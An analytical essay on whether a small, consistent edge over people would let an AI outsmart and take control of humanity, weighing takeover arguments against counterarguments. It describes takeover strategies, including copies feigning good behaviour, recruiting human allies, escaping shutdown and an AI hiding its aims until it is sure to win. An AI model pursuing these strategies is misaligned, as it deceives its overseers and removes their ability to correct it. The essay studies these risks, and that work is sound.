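# Whether a small, steady advantage over people is enough to outsmart them

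## What the claim says and what it leaves out

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes describe a future system that works against humans and defeats them. A common objection is that the system would need magical powers. Cleverness does not let anyone read every encrypted message or know what will happen next year, and an AI running in a data centre still depends on mines, factories and power lines. One reply accepts these limits but holds that the AI would not need magic. It would only need to be one step ahead, knowing somewhat more than its opponents and making fewer mistakes, and it would beat them the way some people already beat others.

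### Magic, and what the reply puts in its place

The computer scientist Cal Newport states the objection plainly in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*: "AI is not magic; it's a technology like any other." People raise it against forecasts like those Scott Alexander (2025) mentions in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, in which AI systems get out of a data centre with no outside network connection, build nanomachines from simple components, or transform the economy within months.

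Critics call feats of this kind, which seem to break known limits, "magical capability". The label conflates feats that mathematics or physics forbids with feats that merely look impossible to someone who has never seen them done. Expertium (2025), in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, argues that people are quick to call a feat magical even when other people can already perform it. The post's examples are all human. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, can name the country after seeing a picture for a tenth of a second. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers over the phone to surrender.

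In a small test that bears on this, Alexander gave o3, an OpenAI model of 2025, a series of pictures to locate, after flipping them and removing hidden data that might reveal the location. One showed little more than rocks and the flag of an imaginary country, and the model correctly placed it just north-east of Gorak Shep in Nepal. It put a featureless plain in the correct region on the border of Texas and New Mexico, though its more exact guess was about 110 miles out. It failed on a close-up of a Michigan lawn and could not identify the university in a picture of a dormitory room. Alexander then learned that an expert player, Sam Patterson, had narrowly lost to the same model, and that a few other people had beaten its score on Patterson's pictures. He doubted that comparison, since the pictures were easy and the model had played without the long instructions that improved its results.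 Still, its stated cues, such as vegetation, sky colour and rock type, were ones that people can follow. The model's skill had looked like magic, but it may have been near the top of the human range.

According to the one-step reply, an edge is enough to outsmart people. To outsmart someone is to get one's way against them through better knowledge, planning or execution, and not through greater force. An edge is a modest advantage that holds on average over many decisions, which excludes both a single brilliant guess and a lead so large that the other side never wins.

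Newport attacks a different argument that is easy to confuse with this one. In his account, believers in superintelligence fall back on the idea that an AI slightly smarter than people would build a smarter one, which would build a smarter one still. He calls this a sleight of hand because it excuses them from explaining how anyone would make such a machine. Whether or not he is right, the one-step claim does not need the loop, because an AI that never improved again would keep whatever edge it had.

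### Knowing more and doing better

"One step ahead" conflates two advantages that don't always occur together. The simpler one is knowledge. Suppose a woman buying a second-hand car has read that the gearbox on this model tends to fail at 80,000 miles, and the seller has not. She gets a lower price without needing any cunning.

Operational skill is the ability to carry out a plan under opposition, including timing, secrecy, handling people and recovering from errors. Suppose two managers with the same information want the same slice of a budget. The more skilled one talks to the finance director beforehand, waits to ask until the rival project has missed a deadline, and keeps a smaller request in reserve in case the large one fails. A commenter on Expertium's post thought AI advice could already help with such choices, because people mostly don't try to think them through, and anyone who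 does gets a head start. This was an untested guess, but many opponents don't play as well as they could, which is a plausible source of advantage.

A written test can measure knowledge, but operational skill shows only in contests with other people, where it is hard to distinguish from the effects of money and friends. Expertium's most dramatic example is Joaquín Guzmán, the Mexican drug trafficker known as El Chapo, whose business kept running while he was in prison. Other commenters replied that his brother ran it, and that associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff. Success in ordinary work also has several causes. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on how intelligence affects productivity, lists focus, interpersonal skills, opportunity and experience alongside raw talent as reasons why some people get more done than others. So when someone cites a successful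 person as proof of what a better mind can do, it is fair to ask how much of that success came from intelligence.

### A scale of relative ability

"Smarter than humans" can mean anything from winning slightly more than half the time to never losing. *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, offers a finer scale. It rates a system relative to people, one domain at a time, and takes most of its examples from the history of computer chess.

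| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrahuman | Weaker than people, but capable of a surprising move | Chess programs in 1986, against a human master |
| Par-human | Wins some contests and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | Performs as well as exceptionally competent people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
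| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its performance | Chess programs in about 2016 |
| Optimal | Performs perfectly, so that nothing could do better | Checkers programs in 2007 |

Against the best people in the field, an AI that is "one step ahead" falls between high-human and superhuman. It wins more often than it loses, but it still loses sometimes. The scale has no name for this range, although chess programs took about ten years to cross it, according to Arbital's dates. Against ordinary opponents, a high-human system is already at least one step ahead. The claim does not extend to efficiency or to the related idea of relative efficiency, a lead so great that people cannot predict any of the system's mistakes.

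Arbital also describes a "strongly superhuman" level, at which a system may win even from a much worse starting position. Chess gives both sides the same pieces, but an AI opposing a government would probably start in a worse position. An AI with only a small edge might not be able to overcome that.

Reaching a higher level also does not always mean having reached the ones below it. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so optimal play in that game is not superhuman. A program can shock the best human players and still occasionally make a move that they can see is wrong. Each rating covers a single domain, so an AI might be far better than people at recalling facts, equal to them at writing contracts and worse at winning over a suspicious official. Arbital discourages the phrase "human-level AI" because it suggests a human balance of abilities. "One step ahead" also means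 little unless the domain is specified.

### How large is the opponent?

Much of the evidence in this debate concerns contests with one person at a time, such as a player losing a game, a reader changing his mind, or an employee clicking on a link. People often draw conclusions from it about everyone on Earth, which requires at least two leaps in reasoning.

An organisation is a harder opponent than a person because its members check one another, specialise and replace those who fail. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), observe that a group of people with internet-connected computers can outdo any single human at almost any intellectual feat. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay that takes the danger from AI seriously, also argues that an AI would have to beat governments and militaries, after which individuals would offer little resistance.

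Humanity as a whole is even harder to outsmart, because it includes rival states that would not all fall for the same trick, as well as AI systems working for people. One participant in the discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an essay against AI doom, argued that a single AI would have to outdo the vast majority of other agents, human and artificial, before it could control the world. He thought this extremely unlikely because specialists have such a large advantage over generalists.

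Evidence about individuals has some value for the larger cases, because a large opponent can be vulnerable through one person. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives the example of the head of an AI company. Somebody who won that person's trust would gain influence over software that runs almost everywhere and over a chat service with nearly a billion users. If that is right, outsmarting an organisation sometimes requires outsmarting only one of its members. But the example assumes that boards, colleagues and regulators would not notice or would not act, and their oversight is what makes an organisation harder to outsmart than a person. Success against individuals supports a conclusion about humanity only if someone also shows how the first would lead to the second.

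The size of the opponent also affects what counts as winning. A cheated car buyer can sue, and a firm that loses a contract can bid for the next one. A decisive outcome is one that the losing side cannot later reverse, and an AI with an edge might win many ordinary contests without ever achieving one. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) sets a very high standard for the defeat of humanity: everyone could be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. He expressly excludes subtle manipulation. A loss can also become hard to undo in less violent ways. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers an AI so deeply built into power grids, financial networks and communications that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. People could still switch it off, but doing so would cause more harm the longer they waited.

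### Ability without motive

The one-step claim concerns only what an AI could do if it tried. Karnofsky sets aside whether any AI would try at the start, by asking readers to suppose that, for some weird reason, people keep building systems that band together against them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also separates these questions, treating the idea that AI agents would tend to seek power as one premise in the argument for catastrophe and the danger posed by a superhuman agent that did seek it as another. One reason to accept the second premise is that a superhuman agent would probably succeed. The one-step claim concerns whether an agent only slightly better than people could succeed too.

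A person can therefore accept that a small edge would be enough and still expect no trouble, because she expects AI systems to have harmless aims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that resources and freedom of action could help a system reach many different goals, but that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. An AI could also want control and be unable to get it. In its review of a recent book on extinction by AI, Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, lists three open questions, including whether a hostile AI would succeed and how hard it is to give AI the right aims. The claim also leaves open when an AI will be a step ahead of people, and at which tasks.

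### Three positions and four questions

According to the first position, a small, steady advantage is enough, because an AI that repeatedly made slightly better choices than its opponents could end up in control without doing anything that could be called magic. According to the second, being cleverer is not enough to win. Barak and Edelman, for instance, expect diminishing returns from cleverness in long-range strategy, and they expect people with AI tools to remain competitive. According to the third, whether a small advantage is enough matters little in practice, because the real gap will be far larger.

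Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the third position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book that Lawfare reviewed. They briefly define superintelligence as a machine that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task", without specifying by how much. A narrow lead over the best person in each field would meet that definition, so the size of the gap has to be argued separately. The public case for alarm usually assumes a large gap. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks public arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found twelve speakers who argued that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity and four who argued that the gap in intelligence would make AI uncontrollable. The first chain begins with AI systems becoming "vastly more capable". The second begins with an AI that only passes human level, but its next step is about a "vastly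 more intelligent" one.

The first and third positions can both be true, at different times. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, pointed out that if AIs roughly as good as people exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, the later systems will arrive in a world already full of the earlier ones. That would give people help they lack today. The one-step claim would matter most during the years when AIs and people were nearly equal.

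These positions differ on four questions, and the first is whether small advantages add up. An edge that is barely noticeable in one decision may grow over a thousand if each success makes the next one easier. It may also have no lasting effect if luck outweighs it or if the other side learns from its losses.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* opens with a disagreement between its author and a friend about whether ability can be turned into power. The friend held that the market for power is mostly efficient, meaning that few easy gains are left, and that people, unlike software, adapt once someone starts to exploit them. The author replied that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte did take over states. Both could be right about the cases they had in mind, since most people with such ambitions fail, but those who succeed are better remembered.

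Resources and numbers might outweigh skill altogether. People control the armies, banks and power stations, but Karnofsky argues that AIs could have the advantage in numbers. He assumes AIs no cleverer than humans and estimates that the computing power used to create the first of them could run several hundred million copies for about a year. His argument supports the one-step claim less than it first seems to, because the AIs in it win by outnumbering people rather than outthinking them.

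Some ciphers are provably secure, and some events are too chaotic for anyone to forecast, but such limits protect people only if the AI's plan runs into them. An opponent who can persuade a clerk to read a message aloud doesn't need to break the cipher. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) also argues that limits on intelligence are no obstacle as long as they lie above the human level. In the comments on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader asked for separate discussions of what no intelligence could do and how far an AI could surpass people, since there may be a great deal of room between the two.

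## The case that a small, steady advantage is enough

No single author sets out the whole case that a small edge is enough. Its defenders each argue for a part of it, and the parts fit together into five premises:

1. An AI makes somewhat better decisions than its opponents, and it does so consistently, in most of the fields that matter.
2. Where people compete, a slightly better decision can bring a much larger reward.
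3. Rewards accumulate, because each success makes the next one easier.
4. The contests that an AI can win in this way include the ones that settle who controls institutions, infrastructure and weapons.
5. Its opponents neither catch up nor take back what it has gained before the outcome becomes decisive.

The conclusion needs all five. Even if an AI beat people at negotiation in every test, the argument would fail if the losers could copy its methods within a month. Defenders have written much more about the rewards of competition and how they build up than about how an agent that wins contests comes to control events.

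### From slightly better answers to much larger rewards

The essayist Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* defends the premises about reward against critics who draw on computational complexity theory, the study of how much more work a problem takes as it grows. Finding the shortest route through five cities is easy, but each extra city multiplies the number of possible routes, and soon there are too many to check. The critics infer that a cleverer machine would face the same limits as people.

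One of them, Ramez Naam, supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of its own level. Branwen answers that the AI could reach 100% by copying itself. Naam was attacking runaway self-improvement, which the one-step claim does not need. But Branwen restates the objection in a broader form that would defeat the one-step claim too:

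1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard.
2. Anyone can solve hard tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. A slightly greater reward has only small long-term consequences.

If all this is true, even the best AI would change little. Branwen accepts the logic but disputes the premises. He points out that the proofs of hardness mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, and practical work seldom demands either. For example, by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. An agent can also make a problem easier by changing it. Warehouse robots that steer badly, for instance, do much better once somebody paints lines on the floor.

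Complexity theory deliberately leaves out the speed of the hardware and the quality of the code, so two agents can face the same steep curve while one is well ahead of the other. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that robots would not have to solve every hard problem quickly to defeat humanity. They would only need to be smarter than us and have "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution (heuristics are rules of thumb). As in the one-step claim, Aaronson compares machines with people rather than with perfection. But he was explaining what a mathematical conjecture fails to rule out, and he did not estimate how much better the heuristics would have to be.

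Branwen's reply about rewards matters most for the one-step claim. He argues that in competition, a small advantage can bring a disproportionately large reward. A horse that wins a race by a fraction of a second still takes the prize. A shipping company that removed the last 1–2% of waste from its route planning would gain a major advantage, because its profit is only a few per cent of its revenue. If such a company takes in $100 million and spends $97 million, cutting its costs by 1% raises its profit from $3 million to nearly $4 million, an increase of about a third.

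These examples show that a narrow margin can win a large prize, but not that the same competitor will keep winning. The horse that won by a nose may lose next week. The shipping company keeps its extra profit only until a rival buys the same software and lowers its prices. Branwen also chose contests that reward narrow margins, whereas a tenant who argues slightly better than his landlord may get only slightly better terms.

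He says slightly greater rewards would have small long-term effects only if nothing like compound interest existed, but companies, countries and people can all build on earlier gains. He adds that many achievements depend on several qualities multiplied together, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity, so a small improvement in each can produce a large one overall. Repetition has a similar effect. In his chess example, a program's edge over the best human player is greater across a match than in a single game. *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes how differences multiply within a single project. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as a colleague's, and who takes twice as long over each step, needs four times as long to finish.

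Branwen's essay succeeds as a rebuttal, because if even one of his objections holds, complexity theory gives no reason to expect AI to be weak. But this doesn't show that a small edge is enough. He concludes that anyone who argues from complexity theory that AI will be limited must show how computing resources affect ability, and how ability affects economic, military or social outcomes. People who expect a small edge to be decisive need the same analysis, and he does not supply it.

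### From winning games to controlling events

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* comes closest to stating the one-step claim outright. It argues that a machine could take power from people, and would probably kill them, if it were "slightly more consistently good at making decisions than any combination of humans" opposing it. The essay says its argument doesn't rely on magic, and it dismisses runaway self-improvement as a bogeyman, since people already improve themselves and their surroundings every day. The word "slightly" is misleading, though, because a machine slightly better than every possible group of people would be far better than any one person.

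The essay uses competitive games to explain consistency. As players improve, they stop making mistakes that an opponent can exploit. The Go player Toshiro Kageyama's standard for an expert amateur is getting through a game without any such mistakes, and professionals start from that level. The essay also gives rough figures for *Dota 2*, a video game for two teams of five. Ratings run from 0 to about 14,000, and an average player has 2,000 or a little more. Each extra 1,500 points triples a player's odds of winning. A top player in an average game is eight such steps ahead, which gives odds of 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1.

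Eight steps are a huge advantage. One step gives odds of 3 to 1, so the weaker side still wins a quarter of the games. The essay's other example, a drunk grandmaster who beats ten ordinary opponents without seeing the boards, also depends on a very large gap. Both examples support the view that a big lead is overwhelming, which few people dispute.

A player with a winning record may still make mistakes that opponents can exploit. In 2017 a *Dota 2* bot that had learned mainly by playing against itself beat top professionals. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI*, players who had seen its tactics then adapted and beat it fairly easily. This early bot doesn't show how strong current systems are, but its defeat suggests that an advantage over people who have never met a strategy may shrink once they have studied it.

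The essay's weakest step is from games to events. The author traces "intelligence" to Latin words for "choose between" and defines it as whatever enables an agent to choose what happens, even against active opposition. By that definition, a machine more intelligent than all humans automatically gets its way, and the author says no further steps are necessary. But engineers build machines that write better code or make better plans. The argument was supposed to show that such a machine could also get its way against opposition, which a definition can't do.

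The author also uses chaos theory, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, to argue that a slight advantage would soon leave people powerless. But chaos magnifies bad decisions as well as good ones and makes the results of both harder to foresee. An agent would benefit only if it could correct its course faster than its opponents could.

Games also have rules that both sides accept and a prize that the winner is sure to get. Outside a game, the loser may refuse to hand over the prize, call in allies or shut the winner down. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki distinguish intelligence from agency, resources, authority and coordination, all of which affect what a system can bring about. Suppose an AI knows the best way to invest a pension fund, but only the trustees can move the money. Its knowledge won't affect the fund unless they take its advice or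 it gets hold of their passwords.

The Sienickis allow for both routes. A system may have more technical access than anyone authorised, or it may influence a person who has the right to decide. They add that a specialised system can have serious effects without being better than people at everything, if it is widely used or has a role in important decisions. High general ability therefore matters less than the one-step claim suggests, and access matters more.

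### Control without a contest

People might also give an AI control without losing any contest to it. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* touches on this when it says that rational designers will prefer reliable machines to unreliable humans. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea in detail. It argues that even incremental improvements in AI could lead to a permanent loss of human influence, without a sudden jump in ability or a coordinated attempt by AIs to seize power.

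They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because both depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and payment for labour has stayed at about 60% of it for over a century. Companies need customers with wages, and governments need taxpayers. If AI systems did most of the work, firms that kept close human oversight would lose business to firms that did not. A government that relied on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies making those profits could use them to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

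This supplies much of what the argument from games lacks, because it explains how a modest advantage at ordinary work could turn into control and why people might fail to take control back. But it describes people being replaced, which doesn't require outsmarting them. AI could even replace people without being better than they are. In *Slopworld 2035*, a short story, a client hires an AI architecture service that never tells him when his ideas are unworkable. He has to pay for some repairs afterwards, but the service is so cheap that he still makes more money than he would have with a normal firm.

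*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that gradual scenarios don't describe the social systems they rely on in enough detail. Kulveit and colleagues' account depends on how voters, courts and trade unions would respond over many years, and AI's slightly better performance at work does not determine their response.

### How good the opponents are

The size of an AI's advantage depends on its opponent as well as on the AI. Miessler (2026) wrote *AI Only Has to Beat 3/10* amid excitement about Mythos, an Anthropic model that many expected to break through strong computer defences. He thinks people rate human companies, workers and security teams at about 9.5 out of 10 and assume that AI must reach 9.7 to beat them. He rates them at about 3. He says companies have survived because their competitors were just as bad, and that a decent attacker could break into most of them with a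 few days or weeks of effort.

An AI that performs at level 5 would therefore win easily despite its flaws. It would also spread quickly. Miessler writes that in 2019 an attacker at level 9 could hit only a few companies, but that now or soon the same person could build an automated system at level 7 and use it against millions of companies whose defences are at level 3.

Miessler admits that nobody knows what his numbers would mean, but security firms can test the underlying claim by counting how often a competent attacker gets in. If he is right, the first premise is easier to satisfy than it looks, because an AI could be consistently better than its actual opponents but still worse than the best people.

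Miessler's argument works better for widespread damage than for a decisive outcome. An attacker could rob a million badly run companies without beating the best-defended armies or intelligence services, which would matter most in a struggle for control. His two predictions are also in tension. If companies replace workers at level 3 with AI at level 5, an attacker no longer faces an organisation at level 3. An organisation can improve by using the same AI as its attackers, even if, as Miessler says, humans won't suddenly improve to match AI.

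The software engineer Ian Duncan shares Miessler's low opinion of existing defences, but in *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026) he worries more about cheap, AI-powered hacking of brittle infrastructure than about a rogue superintelligence. He also fears that a handful of companies will use public alarm to keep everyone else away from the technology. Weak defences can therefore support the view that small advantages are dangerous, but not the view that an AI would end up in charge.

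### Many copies instead of better ones

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat people through their numbers, even if they were no more skilled. He imagines several hundred million copies of an AI, each able to do roughly what a person working remotely at a computer can do. He assumes that creating the first such system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing used to create it could therefore run it for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each.

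That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky regards this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

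People could switch off the computers, so the AIs in his scenario behave well at first, while companies and armies put them to work, much as a population planning a revolt avoids hopeless early attacks. Meanwhile they use persuasion, threats or honest offers to recruit human allies, who rent buildings and servers for them. Once they have a base that people cannot easily shut down, they build up weapons and equipment there. He thinks even a world that had created very few AIs would not be safe, because one that escaped could make money, rent computers and copy itself.

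Having more negotiators is different from having a better one. A thousand equally good negotiators can hold a thousand meetings at once, but each will get the usual terms, while a more skilful negotiator will get better ones. Greater numbers help most when a task can be divided into parts or when someone can recognise a good answer on sight. For example, a thousand lawyers looking for a loophole may find one that any single lawyer would have missed, which makes the group appear more skilful than its members. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that even an AI trained only to imitate people might surpass human abilities just by replicating itself, since millions of copies could exchange information far faster than people can.

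Some tasks gain little from extra copies of a system. *Intermediate Superintelligence* suggests that a million Einsteins working on one project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experiments. Copies also tend to share the same faults, so a trick that fools one may fool them all.

The argument also depends on Karnofsky's assumption that the copies band together. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that AIs at different companies would likely have trouble coordinating. He also thought that people might be able to make a takeover very hard, or basically impossible, while AIs were still near the human level. The interview also covered a hopeful case in which several responsible companies use their own AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. In his view, the side with 90% of the resources has usually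 won historically. If most of the copies keep working for people, people have the advantage in numbers.

His most useful addition to the one-step case was a strategy that requires very little skill. An AI that wanted power could be helpful and harmless and wait while people put it in charge of more and more and made its successors stronger. That would avoid the step from winning contests to controlling events, because there would be no contest until the AI was sure to win. The AI would still have to hide its aims the whole time.

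### Restatements in 2026

Recent warnings tend to describe AIs that are both numerous and much more skilled than people. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing in about 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as giving it 50 million inhabitants, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". Either advantage alone might be enough to cause alarm, so the example can't show whether a small edge would be. Linch's *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026) sets a lower threshold. Its argument requires AI that is better than the best humans at almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks, and any margin would satisfy that wording.

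*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers how a state might turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. The state would do this through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development. Unlike *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, this account relies on AI self-improvement and has people in command of the winning side.

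Some forecasters would choose to pause AI development at a stage close to one step ahead. Rodriguez and Cox summarise an interview about "Plan A", a scenario in which countries agree to pause development in the mid-2030s. By then AI outperforms top experts. It resembles humans but is cheaper and faster, and its numbers double once or twice a year. The scenario's authors prefer this to every alternative they considered, which suggests they think people could keep control of such systems if they prepared for them. One of them still put the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at about 15%.

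## The case that being cleverer does not win by itself

Most of these warnings assume that an agent that thinks better than people will end up with more power than they have. Critics often accept that AI will outthink people at many tasks, but they don't believe this would put it in charge.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists the gaps she sees in the argument that AI could destroy humanity. She uses "superhuman" to mean only somewhat more capable than the most capable person, so her objections apply directly to an AI with a small advantage over people.

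### What one mind can do alone

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Much of Bob's power comes from other people's intelligence. Alice and everyone who lived between them made discoveries, shared them and saved them. Bob can also coordinate with strangers through banks and instant messages, whereas Alice had at best an occasional meeting of several tribes.

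Grace therefore rejects an argument often used to introduce the danger, that humans rule other animals because they are cleverer, so anything cleverer than humans will rule humans. Without a society, human-level intelligence gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". Within a society, someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of what anyone can buy, rather than technology that is twice as good.

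The Manhattan Project needed a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician of legendary ability. Grace estimates that anyone who expects an AI somewhat smarter than a person to make better weapons by itself is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

She notes an exception in a footnote. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. The first AI to solve a 10 is only slightly better than the best human, but it has overtaken all of society, because a crowd of people who can solve 9s still can't solve a 10. Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software may be a problem of this kind, but building an air force is not.

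Grace also gives the best reply to her own argument. AI systems can read most of what people have written down, and she guesses that they will easily beat people both at drawing on that knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If so, they may do better against people than a comparison of individual minds suggests. But she notes that some knowledge exists only in habits and equipment. A factory's owner, for example, benefits from its builders' know-how even though nobody wrote it down. She adds that people may refuse to give AI systems the jobs, rights and attention that let a person use what society knows.

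Her argument is therefore strong against the idea that a lone AI will outdo civilisation within weeks. It is much weaker against the idea of a large population of AIs that share what they learn, as Karnofsky imagines. Grace thinks the outcome depends on how much thinking the AIs do in total and how much of it serves their own goals. AIs that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but AIs that together matched a million human civilisations probably could. Nearly every case people argue about lies between these two.

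### Money, allies and legal standing

Intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty. Grace knows of no reason to think that a difference in intelligence must eventually outweigh differences in all these other advantages. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. Among people, high scorers on intelligence tests earn only moderately more than average, and Mensa, a society for such people, "isn't a major force in the world".

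An AI might start with none of these other advantages. It couldn't own property or vote, and the money it earned would go to its owners. Grace expects a moderately superhuman AI to sell its work, as households do, instead of stockpiling inventions for itself. The benefits would then go mostly to society and the AI's owners.

She separates two easily confused ideas. The first is that whoever has more control now will have an even larger share later. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will have a larger share later, even if they start with less. Defenders of the one-step claim need the second idea, but their appeals to compound growth often support the first. If gains build on earlier gains, people have the most to build on because they own nearly everything. An AI could overtake them only if its resources grew faster than theirs for long enough.

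The gnats are a poor comparison because elephants have no reason to rule them, and a struggle for control needs two sides that want the same thing. An AI might get what it lacks by earning money through a human partner or by working for an institution that already has legal standing. But both routes depend on people who can refuse or take a cut, and only the AI has that disadvantage.

Grace's example of corporations is harder to answer. A large company pursues goals, can do far more than any individual, seeks power and doesn't share all our values. The usual argument about AI would seem to prove that companies will destroy us, yet most people regard them as a manageable problem. One could reply that the people in a company can restrain it from inside, or that companies aren't clever or consistent enough. Grace accepts that such differences may matter but says the argument about AI must then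 include them. The strongest reply seems to be the one about employees, since an AI that did its own work would have no staff to refuse an order or talk to a newspaper. The absence of human staff would then be part of the danger, along with superior intelligence.

Overall, she thinks enough of the open questions might turn out badly to make existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she can't see how anyone would conclude that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

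### People with tools against an AI with plans

People also become more capable as their tools improve, and Grace points out that AI competes with people who have the latest tools. An AI artist in late 2022 would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human using an image generator in late 2022.

She grants that an AI acting alone would keep some advantages over a person with equivalent tools. It would know the final goal at every step, and it wouldn't have to stop to consult anything. She expects this to matter mainly for small, quick tasks. For example, someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone can use a calculator before a large financial decision. She allows an important exception for strategic situations that change rapidly, where an AI would have a substantial advantage. A fight for control could easily become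 such a situation.

Barak and Edelman develop the same comparison more fully. They assume, for the sake of argument, an AI far better than all humans in many fields, so if they are right, an AI with a small edge would do even worse. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Both have good engineers, so the AI-run firm can pull ahead only through better leadership.

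Barak and Edelman think greater intelligence would gain an AI little in leadership, because leaders pursue long-term goals. People can judge a bridge design or a piece of software as soon as it exists, but nobody can confidently judge a ten-year strategy until a company has tried it. The further ahead a forecast reaches, the more chance events affect it, until an elaborate model does no better than a rule of thumb and extra intelligence doesn't help. This happens with weather forecasts, and Barak and Edelman think it happens with economic forecasts too. They also note that Swedish chief executives scored lower on average than Swedish doctors on army entrance tests, which they take as a sign that human leadership depends on something other than intelligence.

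They also doubt that a sensible board would obey an AI chief executive. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to win market share, and the directors could check its reasoning. But a strategy too complex for people to follow would be like a chess program's queen sacrifice that only an enormous tree of possible replies can justify, and the board would have to trust the strategy blindly for years.

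Such a strategist would also be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, and if the reward comes only after a long series of actions, it learns nothing from most attempts. If each action had a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a series of 100 actions would succeed only about once in 170 attempts.

AI systems have become much better at long jobs since Barak and Edelman wrote. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026), with three colleagues, examined Google's report that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticised Google for not releasing the instructions, code or logs, but still counted the result as part of the growing evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help. This evidence weakens the point about training more than the point about strategy.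 Tests can show whether an operating system works, so by Barak and Edelman's definition the agents had a short-term goal, however long they spent on it.

Readers of Barak and Edelman's essay raised two objections. One reader wrote that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan that works, so the burden is on Barak and Edelman to show that none would. Another questioned the division between engineers and leaders. Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, was a long-term plan whose value became clear only when Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many company bosses plan only as far as the next quarter.

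A stronger objection is that an AI may not need a long-range plan. It could pick up money, access and allies in short steps, each within the range where intelligence does help, and change course whenever something unexpected happened. Barak and Edelman would answer that people will have short-term AI too, and could use it to build software that is mathematically proven to be secure. The outcome then depends on whether people's tools are as good as the AI's, whether people use them in time, and whether the tools are trustworthy. A footnote to their essay gives some reason for doubt, since teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs alone, but the human partner now seems to be unnecessary.

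Grace adds that some tasks leave little room to do much better than the best humans. She guesses that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be. But she lists competition among the tasks that probably leave plenty of room, because a competitor only has to be better than the opponent. This supports the one-step claim, though she also describes a world in which such gains cancel out, with better advertisements meeting more resistant customers and brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers.

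### Cats, emus and other people

*Complexity no Bar to AI* and similar essays discuss hard problems as the obstacles to intelligence, while the programmer Maciej Cegłowski focuses on uncooperative animals. In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), he imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking can study the cat's behaviour for as long as he likes, but he can't make it go in if it doesn't want to. Cegłowski thinks Hawking's disability makes the comparison fair, because an AI on a server would also be unable to move things itself and would have to talk people into doing things.

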